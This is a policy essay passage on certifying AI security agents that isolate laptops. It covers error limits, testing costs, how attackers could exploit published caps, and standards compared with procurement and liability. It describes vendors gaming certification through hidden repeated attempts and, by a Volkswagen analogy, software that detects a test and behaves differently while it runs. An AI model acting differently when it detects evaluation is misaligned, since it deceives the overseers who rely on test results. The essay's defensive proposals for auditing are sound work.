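Standards can easily fall behind the technology. NIST held its first workshop on the Cyber AI Profile in April 2025, but *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) came out 16 months later. NIST is aware of the problem, and its researchers say in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) that practical evaluations and work with industry are the key to faster adoption.

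Requirements that limit errors tend to last longer than those that prescribe a technique. A requirement to use a particular filter against hidden instructions could be obsolete within months, whereas a limit on false containment would make sense for any agent, whatever model it runs on. The committee might want to tighten that limit every year, which is easier if the figure is in an annex that it can revise separately.

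Vendors will also build their agents to pass the test. An agent exactly at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, so a vendor that could make 14 attempts in secret would have a better than even chance of a certificate. The laboratory should therefore register every attempt in advance and publish the failures. It should also keep its test cases secret, and sometimes buy the product anonymously to test the version customers receive. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution only while it was running.

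Attackers can read a published standard. If it required every certified agent to stop after isolating 20 laptops in an hour, an intruder would know to trigger 20 false alarms before starting the real attack. The standard should require a cap but let each customer choose and conceal the number. Publishing the pass mark does less harm, because an intruder gains little from knowing that the agent isolates a laptop in response to no more than 0.1% of harmless alerts.

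The cost of testing is a harder problem. If testing an agent costs $300,000, a vendor with 5,000 customers can recover the cost by charging each $60, but a new vendor with 50 customers would have to charge $6,000. Certification could therefore leave the market to a few large suppliers, and more organisations would share the same flaws. Governments could pay for a shared laboratory, and a standard could require fewer trials for less dangerous powers. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, an agent limited to isolating five a day can do at most $1,000 of damage a day, so 300 trials may be enough. For payments servers, even 3,000 trials are arguably too few. With one legitimate alert a day on such a server, a 0.1% error rate means a wrongful shutdown about every three years, each costing $500,000.

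### Standards compared with other instruments

| Instrument | Speed | Force | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Slow: often about three years for an international one | None by itself | Enough to agree on a test and a limit |
| Certification | Slowest to start, because it needs a standard first; then weeks or months per product | Strong if buyers, insurers or the law require it | Independent results for the exact version sold |
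| Procurement rules | Fast: a buyer can add a clause to its next contract | Binding on that buyer's suppliers | Whatever the buyer asks for, such as a month in shadow mode |
| Liability | Courts can often apply existing law, but a case may take years | Binding, but only after harm | Records of what the agent did and who could have prevented it |

An advantage of liability is that nobody has to agree on a test beforehand. A court can examine what happened to one hospital and decide whether the vendor or the hospital was careless. The court would still need some idea of what a careful organisation does, which it could take from a published standard or something like the due-care conditions in *SecODD*. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to improve an agent if the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees.

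Procurement is the quickest way to get any testing done. A large hospital group could put the false-containment clause in its next tender, while a single small hospital would probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms or buy jointly with others. One buyer may also write a bad requirement. If ten hospital groups each choose a different limit and test, vendors will have to run ten tests, and nobody will be able to compare the results.

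The groups could avoid this by agreeing on one clause and giving their shadow-mode results to a standards committee. The 0.1% limit in the clause above is only an illustration, and a committee choosing a real limit today would have very little data to base it on.
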